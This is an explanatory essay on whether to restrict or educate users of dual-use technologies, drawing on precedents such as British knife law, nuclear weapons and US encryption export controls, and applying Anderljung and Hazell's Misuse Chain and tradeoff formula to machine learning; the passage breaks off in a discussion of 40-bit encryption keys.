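# Restrict a Harmful Technology or Educate Its Users? Machine Learning and Other Dual-Use Precedents

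## The question and the range of possible measures

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, often with the same equipment or knowledge. Encryption, for example, can hide both a dissident's messages and a blackmailer's. When such a technology does visible harm, people tend to disagree about the remedy. Some want restriction, meaning any rule or design that limits who can have the technology, what it can do or what people may use it for. A ban is the strictest form. Others want user education: training, warnings, documentation or advice that changes how people use something they remain free to use.

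People who oppose a ban often bring up knives. Jane Teo Jia Yun, the founder of an AI company, did so in *Banning Grok*, an opinion piece in The Rakyat Post about the Malaysian communications regulator's scrutiny of Grok. Grok is an AI chatbot that can alter a picture to show a real person in a bikini. Teo writes that when someone commits a violent crime with a knife, the courts punish the attacker, and nobody bans knives or makes manufacturers blunt them. Photo-editing software could produce the same pictures decades ago, and it stayed on sale. The argument extends easily to the technique behind Grok, machine learning, which governments left legal and universities teach.

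Others would ban tools capable of serious harm. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* calls for a ban on standalone generative AI systems (programs that produce text or images on request) whose makers relied on unlawful scraping (the automated copying of data from websites).

Taggart Tech's *GenAI* (2026), an essay by a former debate coach, describes how this debate usually goes. The side that wants a ban lists many harms but stays vague about enforcement, because opponents can attack every detail. Opponents rarely deny the harms. They reply that less restrictive rules can manage them, that a ban would create a black market, that nobody could enforce it, or that other countries would carry on regardless. The essay deliberately offers no evidence for either side because it is about how the arguments are structured.

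The knife argument gives too little weight to ease of use. Teo writes that the difference between a photo editor and Grok is "merely the barrier to entry", but far more people will make a fake that takes anybody one sentence than one that takes a skilled person an hour, even if the two look identical. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, treat ease as central to risk for this reason. They ask what skill and resources a stranger would need to use a published robot design to cause harm, and they rate finished software as more dangerous than a theoretical paper on the same subject.

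### What "dual-use" means

The older sense of "dual-use" concerns military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, with both civil and military purposes. One example, from The Conversation's *Defining dual use research*, is thiodiglycol, a common solvent that is occasionally used in cosmetics and is also an ingredient of mustard gas. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* traces the term to nuclear materials after the Second World War, while Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, found no use of the phrase before 1993. Both may be right, since the 1993 text already treats the idea as familiar.

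The wider sense of "dual use" distinguishes beneficial uses from harmful ones. A contributor to *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates it from 2001, after researchers in Australia had inadvertently made a form of the mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected. The contributor calls the older sense "less moral, and more strategic". A government that sorts goods into civil and military wants to keep control of things it values for either use, while a biologist worried about a lethal virus wants to prevent harm, whoever causes it. Definitions of the wider sense vary in scope. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Harris, Acton and Lin compare a 2004 definition from the US National Academy of Sciences, which covers only deliberate misuse for bioterrorism, with a later one from the University of Maryland that also covers accidents.

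The two senses do not coincide. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a brain scanner that uses quantum sensors to look for blast injuries in soldiers, a military use that few people would call harmful. Stalking someone with a tracking device is a harmful civilian use.

Disputes over bans and education depend on the wider sense of "dual use", which is a problem because it covers nearly everything. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, asked researchers who build text-generating software about its possible ill effects, and 23 replied. One called the question ridiculous because anyone could ask the same about matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. That is a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't justify ignoring the harm. Williams-Jones, a bioethicist, accepts this limit in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, writing that the concept "does not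 tell us what to prohibit or permit". In Williams-Jones's view, it can still prompt people to match the strength of a response to the size of the risk.

Machine learning is dual-use in both senses. A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer. In deep learning, the form behind most current AI, data passes through layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections each time the system makes a mistake in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a system trained on images, whose first layers may learn to detect edges and deeper ones whole faces. Engineers can use the same procedure to train one system to spot early signs of disease and another to pick out targets for a drone. A single system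 often serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and a list like that is as useful for breaking into the software as for repairing it.

### Three sources of harm

Deliberate misuse is use intended to cause harm. For instance, criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

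In careless use, the user causes harm unintentionally, through error, ignorance or overreliance. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came into contact with live anthrax because an incomplete laboratory procedure had failed to kill the spores, as The Conversation recounts. With AI, careless use typically takes the form of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without checking it enough.

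Some harm occurs even when everyone uses a product as intended. In *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026), Amnesty International objects to one such harm, the collection of personal images and social media activity to train the models. The collection happens before anyone uses the models, so considerate use cannot undo it. Whether it is unlawful is disputed. The case against a ban in Taggart Tech's essay includes the reply that most of the data was freely available and that courts have mostly declined to find an infringement of intellectual property. That reply addresses copyright rather than Amnesty's complaint, which is about privacy.

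Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give an older example of harm without a culprit. On one account of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to start and widen the war, even though the trains ran as they should. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who see misuse look for ways to deter a malicious person or deny them access, while people who see an accident want a more careful engineer. When the risk comes from the whole situation, changing one person's behaviour may do little to reduce it.

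Real cases can be hard to classify. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. This could count as carelessness or as a product defect. Training about the brake would probably not have helped, since the engineers knew what they had disabled.

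### Whom education can reach

Education works on people who would act differently if they knew more, such as careless users. Van Miltenburg's respondents suggested teaching these users the limits of language technology, how to judge its output critically, and when to use it at all. But deliberate misusers such as fraudsters already know that they are hurting people, and understanding the tool better makes them more effective at it.

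Education can also be aimed at the makers of a technology, and there is some reason to think they need it. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many life scientists may not recognise that others could misuse their work. Righetti and Boulanin find that most technical universities offer no dedicated class on responsible research, and they put education first in their plan for robotics because the other steps depend on it. Teaching makers can also have a wider effect than teaching users, since one engineer who changes a product changes it for every customer.

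But makers lose control of their work once they release it. Betaflight is free flight-control software for multi-rotor drones, and Ukrainian manufacturers now use it to build kamikaze drones. Righetti and Boulanin note that military use is not necessarily misuse. Still, a seminar for Betaflight's programmers would not have determined how others later used the code. The Uber case points to another limit of educating makers, since even a well-informed maker may give way to commercial pressure.

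The technology also affects people when others use it on them. Replying to a survey respondent who remarked that nobody has to use AI who does not want to, van Miltenburg says that almost all the harms on the survey's list come from other people's use. Teaching can help potential victims who have a decision to make. For example, someone who knows that software can imitate a relative's voice can hang up and call the relative back. Teaching does little for someone whose photograph a stranger has altered, or whose old posts a company has copied into its training data, because nothing they could learn now would reverse what happened.

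### From a total ban to no action

The claim that "we did not ban knives" is only partly true in Britain, where any adult can buy a kitchen knife but some other types are illegal altogether. It is a crime to carry most knives in public without a good reason, or to sell most knives to anyone under 18. The government's guidance, *Selling, buying and carrying knives and weapons*, gives a maximum of four years in prison for illegal carrying and exempts small folding pocketknives that do not lock. Flick knives have been banned since 1959, and *Ban on knives, firearms and offensive weapons comes into force* records a later extension that made it an offence to keep zombie knives or knuckledusters even in private. *Prohibiting ninja swords* explains that Parliament had already restricted carrying the swords and selling them to minors when the government moved to add them to the list of prohibited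 weapons.

So even the usual example of a tool that nobody bans is subject to a mix of rules. The table lists the main options for any technology, from strictest to mildest.

| Measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Nobody may make, sell or own the thing | Flick knives in Britain |
| Use-based ban | One use is illegal and the others stay legal | Threatening someone with a knife |
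| Licensing | People need permission before they buy, sell or use it | Export licences for dual-use goods |
| Limited access | Only some people can get it, or only on set terms | Robot software for vetted researchers |
| Design changes | The maker removes or blocks a dangerous function | Drones that will not fly in certain areas |
| Liability after the fact | The tool stays available and whoever does harm with it faces punishment or damages | Teo's remedy for fake images |
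| Mandatory training | People must take a course before they use or build it | A compulsory ethics course for robotics students |
| Warnings and documentation | The maker tells users about limits and risks | "Model cards" that list an AI model's strengths and weaknesses |
| No action | The authorities at most keep watch | Ordinary photo-editing software |

Public health has a similar ranking, the "intervention ladder" in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007). It starts with doing nothing and providing information, moves through incentives and disincentives, and ends with restricting and then eliminating choice. Governments need a stronger justification for measures further up the ladder. The council also insists that doing nothing is "an active decision" with its own consequences, so that choice needs a justification too.

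*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the ladder treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy, when some add to it. A rule that makes companies label AI-generated pictures takes a little freedom from the companies but helps viewers judge what they are looking at. *Snakes and ladders* rejects the model outright as likely to produce poor decisions. It also matters whose freedom is counted. For *Assessing support for mental health policies among policy influencers*, a Canadian study, two research assistants placed policies on the ladder by their effect on the general public and left out the effect on industry. Some policies might well have landed on other rungs if they had included it. The order in the table is rough for similar reasons. For example, a licence that anyone can get for a small fee restricts people less than a design change that removes the function most buyers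 wanted.

Banning a technology and educating its users are two ends of a range, and most real policies combine measures from several parts of it. One reason is that a single measure can let some misuse through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes still get harmful answers from a guarded AI model by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and it favours several layers of protection. Another reason is that one technology can do harm in several ways, at different speeds. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, long-term monitoring for those that build up slowly, and tests before release where the damage would be hard to reverse. Restrictions also stop some legitimate use along with the misuse, which governance writers call the Misuse-Use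 Tradeoff, and a milder measure may be enough for part of the problem.

Who is acting also matters. Taggart Tech compares how three software projects responded to code from language models. Zig banned it completely, Rust banned it with some room for experiments, and systemd accepts it if it meets certain standards. A programmer who dislikes Zig's rule can contribute to another project, but a national ban offers no such alternative. The former debate coach, who would happily see generative AI disappear, concludes that individuals should reject it, organisations should regulate or ban it, and governments should only regulate it.

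## How governance writers weigh restriction against education

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rule is mild because it removes only one excuse for inaction. Stronger versions reverse the burden of proof, requiring anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the European Union as precautionary, citing its AI Act, and the United States as preferring to regulate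 only after known harms or market failures.

Waiting for proof of safety can also lead to deaths. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) mentions that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance when acting and waiting both carry a risk of serious harm. Regulators still have reasons to favour delay. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) observes that people blame regulators when something they approved goes badly, give them little credit when it goes well, and rarely hold them to account for refusing something good.

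Acting early also avoids a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. A government can control a new technology fairly easily, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, "control has become costly and difficult", in the words of *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), because businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology. Sandberg adds in *Differential Technology Development* that the people with most at stake rarely know about a technology when they could influence it most.

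Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to act before all the evidence is in, but it doesn't determine which action to take, since an early ban may restrict the wrong thing. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can easily correct or abandon later. Early bans are more likely to work where the harm is obvious from the design. In 1995 governments agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, and Sandberg counts it among the more successful restrictions. According to the Red Cross, it was the first time since governments outlawed exploding bullets in 1868 that they had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle.

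Education is a weak defence against people who intend harm, and it gets weaker as the damage one person can do increases. Suppose a campaign persuades 99.9% of a million people never to misuse a tool. The campaign has done well if the remaining thousand commit petty fraud, but it has failed if any one of them could start an epidemic. Sandberg imagines a world in which household ingredients were enough for a nuclear chain reaction, and thinks civilisation could plausibly have ended once the method became widely known. Relying on a ban has the same problem. None of the bans in Sandberg's survey was completely effective, and Sandberg predicts that somebody will sooner or later develop cheap, easily hidden deadly technologies whatever the law.

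Safety engineers also rank education low as a way to prevent unintended harm, including harm from careless use. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ranks workplace measures by how reliably they protect people. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by replacing it with something safer, then physical safeguards such as machine guards and ventilation. Training and warning signs come next, above only protective equipment such as gloves and masks. A saw guard protects even a tired or new worker, while safety training works only if the worker remembers it at the right moment.

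The ranking fits dual-use technology imperfectly because it orders measures by reliability and leaves out what people lose when the hazard is removed. An employer who gives up a toxic solvent can usually buy a substitute that cleans just as well. But the dangerous property of a dual-use technology is often the one people want, as with a butcher's knife, which has to cut flesh to be useful.

### The case for openness and education

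Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation* that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking first, the opposite of a precautionary default. When problems appear, he considers education, social pressure, voluntary self-regulation and enforcement of existing law "almost always" better than new rules from above. In his summary, the Technology Liberation Front's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he lists education and empowerment first among the alternatives to such rules and warns that precautionary policy threatens technological progress and long-run prosperity.

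"Almost always" is a strong claim, and it depends on mistakes being reversible. If a new gadget burns its owner, a court can award damages and the maker can redesign it, but damages are little help after a pandemic. Thierer's approach also relies on society being able to change course once problems appear, which Collingridge doubted.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different case, specific to AI misuse. They oppose nonproliferation, which means trying to keep a capability out of most people's hands, and favour resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest businesses, but accepting them would help fraudsters.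 Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the main defences in email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and security training for users.

Only the last of these is education. The others protect even people who have learned nothing, so they are more like a machine guard than a safety lecture. Resilience also includes broader measures. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds, including protecting democratic institutions and building the technical and policy skills that defence requires.

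In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think nonproliferation would gain a few months at most, because the core techniques are well known and rivals soon catch up. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, then access to online ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. One breakthrough that made training cheap could still undo the effort, and a society that had relied on nonproliferation would have few other defences.

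Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their precedent. When self-copying malicious programs began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and issued fixes faster. Automatic tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited from these tools because defenders know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds able to knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. They also admit that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

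Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that resilience is hard to achieve in practice, because it needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to spend money and cooperate, and the US federal government has a poor record of organising that. If nobody builds the defences, a few months' delay achieves little, but open access is a bad choice too. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI will behave like earlier inventions. The reply accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may still be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

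### Punishing the offender

Defenders of openness also argue that restriction is unfair because it burdens toolmakers and honest users for what someone else might do. Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. The final wording distinguishes a chemistry teacher from a terrorist's accomplice, even if both publish the same facts.

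Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, find that societies usually deal with intentional harm more by finding and punishing crimes than by preempting them. A court knows what the defendant did and what resulted, whereas the maker of a tool has to guess how people will use it and what will result. But punishment comes after the damage, and it works only if the police can identify offenders and the prospect of prison deters them.

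The law can place liability on someone other than the offender. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder can challenge any unauthorised charge above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Congress moved most of the cost of fraud onto the companies best placed to prevent it, rather than banning credit cards or relying on teaching people to guard them.

### Doubts about warnings

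In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure, a popular form of education, routinely fails. Disclosure laws require businesses, doctors and others to give people information in the hope that they will choose better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that most people don't read the notices, many who do can't follow them, and a notice that would be manageable alone competes with hundreds of others. Lawmakers keep adding more because a new notice costs the state little and offends few people.

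Defenders of disclosure reply that long legal texts are its worst examples and that other designs work better. Ryan Calo, another law professor, argued in 2012 that a notice need not contain words. The click of a phone camera, for example, warns people nearby that someone has taken a picture. Others often cite Los Angeles County, where restaurants have displayed hygiene grades in their windows since 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that after the grades were introduced, hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and attributed the apparent fall in admissions to an earlier salmonella outbreak.

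For dual-use technology, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique applies most strongly to warning labels and terms of use. It applies less to courses in which people practise a skill and learn from their mistakes.

### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to compare these options by dividing misuse into a sequence called the Misuse Chain. Someone first needs the capability to do harm, which may include an AI model, the computers to run it, and other things such as chemicals or convincing social media accounts. The misuse then causes harm, for example when people read a fraudulent message. Afterwards, the authorities and others can respond.

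A government or company can intervene at any of these points. To counter fake political comments, for example, it could limit access to the model that writes them, filter them out before anyone reads them, or prosecute the sender. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to send Idaho 1,001 comments on its health programme for people on low incomes, and officials took them seriously until the student confessed. Partly in response, the federal government added tests to its comment portal to check that senders are human.

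Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene at later points in the chain, because responding to what an offender has visibly done can avoid interfering with everyone else. Spam filters work at this stage, and one study by researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam without anti-spam technology. Media literacy also works at this stage, since a reader who doubts a false story suffers less from it. The chain therefore includes some education for potential victims, but not for the person misusing the tool.

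They think that restricting capabilities becomes worth considering under three conditions:

- **Later measures are too weak.** Nobody has a dependable defence against a nuclear weapon in flight, and retaliation is a terrible substitute, so governments try to limit who can build one.
- **The harm is large.** It may outweigh the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app for removing the clothes from pictures of people. It may also be so severe in absolute terms that even an expensive, carefully designed restriction is worth the money.
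- **Legitimate users barely notice.** An invisible watermark in AI-generated images, for example, lets a platform label them without stopping anyone from making pictures.

Anderljung and Hazell say these factors strengthen the case for a restriction, which need not meet all of them perfectly. Phishing meets few of them. Fraudulent emails look like ordinary ones, a determined criminal can retrain a model to write them, and filters at the receiving end work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suspect that the best defences against phishing limit the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much more hostile to restricting AI, reach the same conclusion.

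### Putting numbers on the tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell measure the Misuse-Use Tradeoff by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio measures how precisely a measure hits the misuse:

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

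The paper defines the Targetedness Ratio inconsistently. Its verbal definition divides the percentage loss of use value by the percentage reduction in harm, but its formula does the reverse. The formula must be the intended version, because the rest of the paper treats a high ratio as good. Under the formula, the product of the two ratios equals the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a product above 1 means that the measure prevents more harm than it removes in benefit.

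A hypothetical tool has 100,000 legitimate uses a year, each worth 10 units, and 100 misuses, each doing 2,000 units of harm. The total benefit is 1,000,000 and the total harm is 200,000, so the Value Ratio is 0.2. A filter stops 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses. If a stopped use loses all its value and a stopped misuse does no harm, the Targetedness Ratio is 80 ÷ 2 = 40, and the filter scores 0.2 × 40 = 8. A total ban that everyone obeyed would stop all legitimate uses and all misuses, so its Targetedness Ratio would be 1 and it would score 0.2. The table adds two other hypothetical filters.

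| Measure | Misuses stopped | Uses stopped | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good filter | 80% | 2% | 160,000 | 20,000 | 8 |
| Total ban | 100% | 100% | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| Inaccurate filter | 26% | 9% | 52,000 | 90,000 | 0.58 |
| Very timid filter | 1% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |

The good filter blocks 2,000 honest uses and only 80 misuses, but it is still worth having because each misuse does 200 times as much harm as an honest use does good. Anyone who looked only at customer complaints would probably scrap it.

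The inaccurate filter does more harm than good. Its percentages come from a real OpenAI classifier from 2023, which recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Low accuracy was a common problem at the time. Anderljung and Hazell describe how a filter on an image generator might block "breast stroke" but allow a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

The score should not decide the matter alone, because the timid filter has the highest score but leaves society better off by only 1,900, compared with 140,000 for the good filter. The score also leaves out the money spent on running a measure and any loss of privacy, both of which Anderljung and Hazell mention as drawbacks. Its accuracy depends on the estimate of what blocked misusers do next. If half of them switch to another tool and do the same harm, the good filter's score falls from 8 to 4.

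The formula also leaves out careless use, a more serious omission for the choice between restriction and education. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional and explicitly exclude accidents and incompetence. Suppose that 1% of the invented tool's legitimate uses go wrong and each error causes 300 of harm. These errors would add 300,000 of harm, more than the deliberate misuse causes. A course that halved them would save 150,000, nearly as much as the good filter, without blocking anybody. Because the formula leaves out that saving, a government that relied on it would undervalue education where it could help most.

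### Whether societies can hold technologies back

Real measures rarely come with numbers like these, so writers on governance argue from precedents. Many believe that restriction is futile because someone will build any useful technology regardless. In his "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strong claim that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites the Industrial Revolution, when England tried to stop its new industrial technologies from spreading abroad but failed to slow them meaningfully. The paper concedes that few technologies have promised gains on that scale, so there isn't much history to learn from.

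Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he reports that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember weapons that exist more readily than weapons that nobody built.

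Maas calls these cases only "candidates", noting that many need much more analysis and that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive. Those projects aren't evidence that societies can resist a technology that looks practical.

AI Impacts, a research group, therefore studied technologies that someone had a strong reason to want. Korzekwa summarises three of its case studies:

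- **Cooling the planet by geoengineering.** It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even research.
- **Nuclear power.** Safety rules have raised the cost of building plants in the United States tenfold.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

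Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt these cases is uncertainty about who would have profited. The world as a whole may gain trillions from a cooler climate, but no company could charge for that benefit. Machine learning has obvious buyers, so the pressure to continue developing it is probably stronger.

Grace's broader argument against inevitability is that economic incentives are often weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace also criticises the idea that a delay is worthless unless it lasts forever, since a ten-year restriction gives people ten years to prepare.

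AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that stopping an invention is easier than stopping its spread. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, it explains, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, it rarely re-forms elsewhere. Once the designs exist, though, other countries can copy them. Much of the evidence for restraint concerns unfinished technologies, so it offers limited support for banning a tool that millions of people already own.

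Sandberg's survey includes more cases of that kind, with mixed results. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. Recreational drugs remain widespread after decades of enforcement, and the most lasting effect of the bans may have been to discourage scientific research on the drugs. The US government had more success restricting online gambling. A 2006 law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, and although some gamblers got around it, the market aimed at Americans stopped growing. Human cloning bans have held, but Sandberg attributes this to low demand.

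Sandberg concludes from such cases that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and in secret, when they have strong incentives to do so, or when many parties are involved. Research and commerce are easier to restrict than the technology itself, because scientists and companies usually obey the law and criminals do not.

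The people who develop a technology can also restrain themselves without a law. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) found only six cases that somewhat resembled AI development. Small fields, obvious risks and the threat of government action all made such efforts more likely. Self-restraint can be fragile, as it was among climate scientists, who largely avoided research on geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, a prominent colleague, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

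### The nuclear analogy

Nuclear technology is the most popular precedent for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Their subjects range from wartime secrecy among physicists to safety rules for power stations, so "the nuclear analogy" is several analogies. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the choice among them matters. They compare accidents with ordinary AI products to those in nuclear power, where accidents did most damage near the plant and governments had no reason to neglect safety to get ahead of one another. They would reserve the comparison with nuclear weapons for military AI.

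Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons point to several differences. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas AI models "spread cheaply once weights are released", as Makrehchi (2025) writes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training.) Private companies lead AI research, while governments controlled early nuclear research. No event has produced agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

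Writers disagree most strongly about whether AI has an equivalent of uranium, a physical input that governments can control. Many of the works in Hatz's review propose advanced computer chips, because only a few companies can make them. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise argues that a government that wants to halt, slow or steer AI development must be able to monitor the training of models within its borders, and that lasting restraint would also need international verification. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such input, because models soon become widely available whoever owns the chips. Both positions are partly right. Controlling chips can slow down whoever wants to train the next large model, but it does little about a model that people have already downloaded. Inspectors will also find chips harder to detect than radioactive material.

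Hatz concludes that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, makes radical proposals easier to discuss, and includes failed plans that serve as warnings. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

### When a precedent carries over

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended studying earlier dual-use technologies for successes and examples of poor regulation, and asked which of their norms would apply to AI. Six features help answer that question for any two technologies.

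| Feature | Restriction is more promising when | Education or open access is more promising when |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Each copy needs a factory or rare skills | Anyone can copy it for almost nothing |
| Chokepoints | Harmful use depends on a scarce input or service | Common equipment is enough |
| Size of the benefits | Few people want it | Many people would lose something valuable |
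| Who is harmed | Users harm other people | Users mainly harm themselves, by mistake |
| Quality of defences | Little can stop the harm once it starts | Potential victims can block or repair it |
| Availability of substitutes | Honest users have a safer alternative | Honest users have none, or misusers can easily switch |

A chokepoint can lie outside the technology itself. Nobody could stop gambling software from crossing borders, but gamblers still needed banks for payments. Encryption code crossed borders just as easily, but its users didn't depend on any comparable service. Substitutes can also reduce misuse without any new restriction. Sandberg thinks illegal file sharing became less inventive in recent years partly because legal streaming was cheap and convenient.

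Two technologies will rarely match on all six features, but a difference matters only if the lesson depends on it. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in Hatz's review attributes this to a suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. That suspicion didn't depend on the physics of uranium, so an AI treaty that favours the leading country could meet the same objection. The later success in limiting the number of nuclear powers is due in good part to the scarcity of bomb material, which makes it a much weaker precedent for software that anyone can copy.

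## Encryption and intrusion software: export controls on code

Encryption software costs almost nothing to copy, yet the United States restricted its export for about fifty years. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Banks need it to move money safely, and criminals can use it to hide from the police. The government limited what companies could send abroad but never what Americans could use at home.

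### Why code counted as a weapon

After the Second World War, hardly anyone outside the armed forces and intelligence services used strong encryption. The State Department therefore treated it as a munition, mainly on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. As Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, munitions rules were far stricter than those for dual-use products, and each export needed its own licence. For a dual-use product such as a copying machine, officials weighed the military risk against trade and asked whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. Computers made it hard to justify treating encryption as a munition, because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

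In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely. The NSA first tried to control such research, but it had no legal power to do so, and by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The agency instead asked academics to show it their papers voluntarily. By 1982 they had submitted 25 "without mishap", according to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019). Products were easier to control than papers, so the government relied on export licences.

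These licences also affected what Americans could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a separate, stronger version for the home market was expensive and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere.

### What a 40-bit key is worth

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on easier export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰ possible numbers, or about 1.1 trillion. If the encryption method has no flaw, an attacker must try the keys one after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys:

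- A 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key.
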